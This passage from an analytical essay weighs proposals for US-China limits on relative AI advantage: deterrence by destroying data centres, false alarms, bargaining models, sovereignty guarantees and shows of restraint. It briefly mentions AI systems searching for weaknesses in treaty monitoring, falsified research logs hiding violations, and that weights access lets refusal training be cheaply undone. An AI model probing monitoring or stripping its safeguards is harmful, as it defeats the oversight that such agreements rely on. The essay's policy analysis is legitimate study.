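Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the punishment even then. Fear of retaliation is useful in nuclear deterrence because it stops each side from striking, but here it would stop the injured state from punishing the cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could either punish it and accept the certain, enormous loss of all its new data centres, or keep them and join the race.

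China might also weaken its own position by striking. Each country would keep its pre-deal chips in storage, out of the other's reach, so destroying everything else would move the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 1.75:1 back to about 10:1. A punitive strike would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. Forethought estimates that this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

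The time available to detect a breakout may also be short. On the AI Futures Project's estimates, AI research that would once have taken a year might take two weeks by 2033. Gan's condition requires about 26 times as much monitoring for a two-week window as for a 12-month one. Even in a few days, a cheating party could copy its models to a safe place or send troops to guard its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each side's armed forces from the countries that host its data centres, and preventing AI systems everywhere from searching for weaknesses in the monitoring.

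Geography makes deterrence harder when there is a third power. If Europe caught up and some of its data centres were within reach of China but not of the United States, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them. China and Europe could then break the agreement together, and the United States could not stop them alone.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this, including that governments might lose their nerve. He describes a case in which some American companies, under a president who strongly favours AI, say that they can now build superintelligence safely and start doing so. Other governments might have doubts but not dare to destroy the data centres. He argues that they would hold back only if, after years of public scrutiny, they thought the project would probably turn out well for them, and he considers that situation far better than the present course. To detect violations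 quickly, he relies on companies publishing their research logs in real time, so that rival firms and foreign governments could spot a violation at once instead of waiting for a monthly audit. That would help with open violations, but those hidden by falsified logs would take longer to detect.

Forethought also raises the possibility of taking the decision away from politicians by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also leave nobody to stop the response to a false alarm.

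### False alarms and first strikes

Radar can detect a nuclear launch within minutes, and each side knows that the other would see it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later comments stress that AI offers no such signal. A government would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a project was dangerous.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes how monitoring a rival's AI progress could produce both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might watch chips and data centres closely but miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information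 that made its progress look slower, and spies sent to monitor a rival could steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce them. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. But a state may find it much harder to tell whether its own research programme looks to a rival like a bid for dominance than to tell that it is attacking a power grid.

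This uncertainty pushes both sides to act early. Arnold argues that if each government expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees the same danger in Plan A's exposed data centres. Nuclear submarines make peace more stable because they can survive an attack and retaliate. A data centre in Mongolia cannot survive an attack, so its owner might feel it had to use the chips for a breakout before losing them.

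This danger is probably greater with seizing data centres than with withholding codes. A state that loses all its data centres can still withhold codes from its rival's chips, so striking first does not protect the attacker's chips unless the attacker has secretly disabled their locks. Seizing data centres takes soldiers, and the side that moves first may be able to defend its own sites before the other reacts.

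A state could also use the threat for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the United States might depend on AI chips more than China does. If both economies were the same size, and losing the data centres cut American output by half and Chinese output by a fifth, China could make itself 1.6 times as large as the United States by triggering the destruction on purpose. Forethought has the opposite worry, that China would have more to lose from triggering it because its stored reserve is so small. Which effect would be larger depends on how much of each economy runs on AI by then, and nobody can know that when the two governments sign.

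Parties might also misuse the means of punishment in lesser quarrels. The same critic imagines Chinese leaders worrying that an unstable American president might destroy everything on a whim. Kokotajlo answers that the consequences would deter such misuse, but that assumes leaders weigh consequences carefully. Aarne and Petrie suggest safeguards for licensing systems, including a rule that any one of several major states can keep a chip running. This rule would prevent abuse by a single government, but a cheat could then escape punishment with the help of one friendly state among them.

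Several of these problems would shrink if the parties had a way to settle disputes before anyone used the switch, as World Trade Organization members have for trade. Plan A leaves disputes to bargaining between the two presidents. *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that this gap is probably deliberate, since any tie-breaking rule that suited either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and thought it best to let governments handle cases as they arose.

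Friedman adds that the parties would still need trust even with monitoring hardware, because they would have to accept a standard of evidence and someone to judge it. He cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. He would start with narrower obligations, concessions that either side could reverse, third-party dispute resolution and a notice period for withdrawal. Reversible concessions would reduce a state's potential losses if its rival cheated, so the parties could rely on smaller threats that they would be more willing to carry out.

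## Who would sign, and on what terms

A state has reason to sign a limit on relative advantage if it prefers the terms to what it expects from an unrestricted race. A follower that expects to fall far behind would be safer under a limit, while a leader that expects to win would give up the benefits of winning. These positions depend on the forecasts, so a leader that expected its rival to overtake it would want to freeze the gap now, while the rival would want to wait.

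A small model shows how much depends on the forecasts. The United States and China compete for future influence worth 100, the winner of a race takes all of it, and racing costs each side 20 in money, accidents and risk of war. A state that puts its own chance of winning at p expects 100p − 20 from racing. An agreement would instead divide the 100 between them. Some division satisfies both sides only if

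p(US) + p(China) ≤ 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4.

| American forecast of an American win | Chinese forecast of a Chinese win | American shares that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 60 to 100 |
| 80% | 40% | 60 to 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 30 to 70 |
| 30% | 70% | 10 to 50 |
| 80% | 70% | None |

An American government that is 80% sure of winning would not accept parity (a share of 50), though an unequal deal might still suit both sides. In the last row, no deal is possible because both governments are optimistic, and that row may be closest to their public statements.

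### The American case for keeping the lead

The US government openly wants to stay ahead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of what he calls super intelligence, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He objected that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

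In May, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He proposed a protocol that was meant to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals but would not have restrained either government.

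American officials still allow some sales of powerful AI chips to China. Around the time of the May summit, the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, for a maximum of roughly 750,000. An H200 is at least as powerful as an H100. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, defended withholding the best technology, saying it would be "dumb" to sell it to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog it".

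*2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, makes the fullest argument against parity. It calls on the United States and its allies to tighten export controls and stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, which Anthropic thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company's main concern is repression, because AI could replace many of the people authoritarian governments have always needed to carry out surveillance and arrests. It also expects that a government controlling a new model could use the model's military abilities within weeks.

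Anthropic considers a close race dangerous in itself. If Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate them. It supports talks with China about safety but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large advantage.

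Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. The concern about repression is serious, but an American lead does little to reduce repression inside China, because a government can watch its own citizens with models that are a year or two old. The safety argument is stronger, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports it. But Brundage's point about domestic competitors applies even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, where several American laboratories are at the frontier.

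A larger lead would help American negotiators get better terms on safety. It would also make them less willing to accept a relative limit, since a government more confident of winning demands a larger share. Anthropic's claim that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression conflicts with the theory of preventive war, which holds that the approach of such an advantage provokes an attack. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that a belief that American companies were close to human-level AI might prompt leaders in Beijing to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

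### Whether China would exploit a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They add that even if nobody cheated, a treaty would slow the leader more than the follower. Instead of a treaty, they recommend denying China chips, software and talent.

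Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could detect. This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to separate peaceful from military use. It is weaker against a limit on chips, because the policy they prefer also depends on knowing where chips are. They describe how badly export controls leak, through false shipping documents and rented cloud computing. Inspectors with access to data centres inside China would see more than customs officers do, though neither would see a secret algorithm.

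States have a mixed record of keeping arms limits. Germany broke the Versailles limits, but the victors had imposed them and Germany had little reason to want them. The United States and Russia both met New START's ceilings by the deadline, and the Balkan states have stayed below their own arms ceilings for almost three decades. Rivals sometimes keep agreements that they can check and still find useful, though these cases don't show that China would comply.

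China could also violate an agreement against Beijing's wishes. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some provincial governments under-reported emissions to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province that depended on an AI company for jobs and prestige might do the same. An American negotiator would therefore want inspectors in China even if Chinese leaders were sincere.

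Opponents also complain that a treaty would slow the leader most, and they are right about most relative limits. Supporters can only answer that the leader would get something worth more in return, such as a lower risk of war or of losing control of AI.

### What China has asked for

China has publicly opposed monopoly in AI but has not proposed a limit on anyone's lead. In July 2025 it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation. Dodge and Hochberg summarise the proposals as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and see the organisation as a way for Beijing to set the rules.

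Xi announced the creation of that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, with 29 founding members. According to People's Daily's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for a strong role for the United Nations and opposed putting one country's security above that of others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, interpreted the speech partly as a criticism of American export controls.

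These statements are consistent with wanting a relative limit, but also with the simpler aim of ending US restrictions on China. Lifting export controls would help China catch up without capping any country's advantage, so China would remain free to overtake the United States.

Whether China would want a cap depends on whether it expects to fall behind. Researchers at Fudan University say the gap with the United States is narrowing. They cite a Stanford report that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026, and they think China could be first to spread AI through its economy even if it never builds the most powerful model. Chinese firms supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. But the researchers acknowledge that private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States.

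Anthropic forecasts the opposite. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind. Anthropic says the people in China who call export controls futile are mostly officials and state media trying to influence American policy. That is plausible, since a government that wants the controls lifted has good reason to say they don't work. But Anthropic wants the controls tightened, so it has a reason to emphasise the executives' worries.

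China's response to the H200 offer suggests that it would reject some ways of closing the gap. The American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. By late May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Researchers at Fudan University say that China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on supplies it considers insecure. China would probably raise the same objection to a treaty that gave it locked copies of American models or chips that needed an American licence.

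### States outside the two leaders

Most other governments have asked for access, training and a say in the rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a China-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue open to every member state. None of this limits the leading states, and the General Assembly could not force them to accept a limit.

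The help on offer is small compared with the gap. Xi promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and promised 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Both are useful, but they would do nothing to stop a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Middle powers are more worried about dependence. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The Cairo Review warns that as American laboratories keep their best systems to themselves and work more closely with their government, even US allies will find it hard to tell how far AI has advanced.

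In 2026, US officials used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that adversaries could get around its safeguards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the order may have pushed other countries to seek their own AI and consider Chinese open models.

A deal between the United States and China could make their lead over other states permanent. If the two agreed on a ratio and then barred newcomers to protect it, other states would be bound by a balance they had no part in setting. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, calling it discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest.

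Some outsiders could block such a deal or set conditions for their consent. American and Chinese negotiators would need Taiwan and South Korea to track chips and memory, and the Netherlands to control lithography machines. In exchange, all three could demand votes, guaranteed access or room to expand their own AI capacity. A poor country with no part in the supply chain has far less to bargain with. It could offer a site for data centres or a vote at the UN, but the United States and China could do without either.

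Outsiders would therefore want a share reserved for them, a date for revising the ratio, and the right to inspect both leaders. They might also prefer continued rivalry to a bad treaty, because the United States and China now compete to supply them. An agreement that gave the two leaders joint control of AI could end that competition.

### Promising not to threaten others

A leading state that rejects a limit on its AI advantage might still promise not to use that advantage against anyone. Aarne and Petrie describe two versions of such a sovereignty guarantee. They expect leading states to vastly prefer a guarantee to a limit, because those states could keep most of the economic benefits of being ahead.

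In one version, the leading state would promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. This would protect nuclear states and the allies their deterrents cover. The other version would ban powerful new non-nuclear weapons that could threaten other states, which would protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs might one day be used to prove that an AI-controlled drone would refuse to take part in an attack, but they call this one of their most speculative ideas.

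The nuclear version has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each side remained open to retaliation. It lasted 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and Russia could not prevent it.

A follower has an even better reason to distrust the promise, because it covers only dangers that negotiators can foresee. Inspectors can look for missile interceptors, but advanced AI might provide another way to disable a nuclear force. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor the leader's entire research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the follower would also be much weaker economically and technologically, with little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie conclude that lagging states may prefer to use their remaining strength early to press for a balance-of-power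 guarantee.

If Fearon is right that AI will not let one nuclear state disarm another, a nuclear follower loses little by accepting the weaker promise, a guarantee of its sovereignty. If he is wrong, the follower badly needs protection, but the guarantee is less credible because the leader would gain a great deal by breaking it.

### Restraint without a treaty

The leader could also try to reassure its rivals without an agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They present this as a way to protect the United States from preventive attack and don't claim it is better than preserving a balance of capabilities.

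The main difficulty is that an aggressive government would also want to look restrained until it was strong enough to attack. Suppose that the leading state would lose 10 units of value if its rival started a preventive war, and that dominating the rival would be worth 50 units to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would give up at most 10 units to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war would also let it gain the 50 later. An aggressive state would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would make to show its restraint.

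A penalty for breaking the promise falls only on a leader that attacks. If the penalty is more than 50, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its promise.

| Kind of cost | Example | Effect on an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Paid whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow published rules | None, since it would pay and attack later |
| Paid only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | Restrains it if the damage exceeds the gain |
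| Deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise | Chips held in another country | Restrains it if the deposit exceeds the gain and it cannot seize the chips back |

Patell and Guest identify two problems that AI makes worse. First, a penalty that looks huge today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer, and a state that dominates the world may not care much about its reputation. Second, intentions change. Even a sincere president may be unable to vouch for the next one, or for their own behavior once they have unprecedented power.

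Proposed steps that the United States could take soon include requiring its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The details would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition would not cover a strike by AI-controlled weapons that was over in an hour and involved no soldiers.

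Rivals could observe some of these steps, such as new laws and appointments, but they could not easily confirm that a secret model followed the published rules or that no such model existed. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Proving restraint in AI itself would therefore require much of the same inspection as a treaty.

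More ambitious measures would take the choice away from the leader. Weapons could contain locks that allow them to fire only after an enemy attack, or a first strike could automatically shut down the attacker's own data centres. The designers would have to make sure that neither side could fake an attack or hide a real one from the system. A lock that stops a weapon from working in certain places would be easier to build, because it would only have to detect the weapon's location. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of control today.

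Restraint can still help, because a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were defeated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It then has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of defeat is above 20%. Suppose it also sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it. The overall chance of defeat is 24%, so the rival attacks. If modest evidence of restraint lowers the last estimate to 60%, the overall chance falls to 18% and the rival waits. But if the rival became certain of the first two, the last estimate would have to fall to 20%, which would take far stronger evidence.

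Restraint by one side works better for calming an uncertain rival than for calming one that can see the advantage coming. It would also have to work again each time the leader's AI improved.

### When a leader has reason to sign

The leader's best reason to accept a relative limit would be fear of the race itself. In the model at the start of this section, an American government that is 80% sure of winning demands at least 60 of the 100. If each side lost 40 by racing instead of 20, that government would settle for 40, and so would accept parity. Even the two optimistic governments in the table's last row could then agree. Convincing evidence that a race would end in war or loss of control might therefore do more to bring about a treaty than any complaint about inequality. But the same evidence might lead the parties to choose an absolute limit instead, unless the leader also needed to reassure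 a rival that feared domination.

A leading state might also sign because it expected its advantage to fade. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West will control key parts of the chip supply chain for five to ten years. They take this as a reason to press the advantage while it lasts, but it could equally be a reason to trade it for a favourable ratio. But China would have read the same forecasts. If it expected to catch up in seven years, it would have little reason to accept a permanent 3:1 disadvantage today, though it might accept a ratio that narrowed on a fixed schedule.

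Agreement may be easier while neither side can tell who will be ahead. In the model, the range of acceptable deals is equally wide whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of being ahead add up to 100%, but equal terms fall in the middle of that range only if both estimates are near 50%. This favours negotiating early, before a breakthrough makes one side confident. However, governments rarely give up much to avoid a danger that seems distant, and it may take a breakthrough to persuade them that the danger is real.

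The follower can improve its bargaining position if it has something the leader needs. China restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in response to American controls. It could offer a reliable supply of these minerals, or agree to limits on industrial robots and drones, where it leads. A treaty covering both countries' strengths would be harder to write, but the United States would no longer be the only side giving something up. Using threats is riskier, because a leader that felt threatened might speed up its AI development.

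The leader would also want terms that limited its losses if the agreement failed. It could insist on seeing inspections work before it slowed down, and begin with steps it could reverse, as Friedman recommends. It would probably reject any plan that required it to destroy chips before it could check on its rival.

A US president who wanted a formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which never approved SALT II. The president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it, so China would value it less.

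Neither government yet has an institution that could carry out such a deal. Asia Society finds that the officials who understand AI models mostly lack authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. The White House forced out the center's new director in April 2026, four days after he started. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Until both governments have people who can test frontier models, and leaders who will act on the findings, neither could confirm that the other was within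 an agreed limit on capability.
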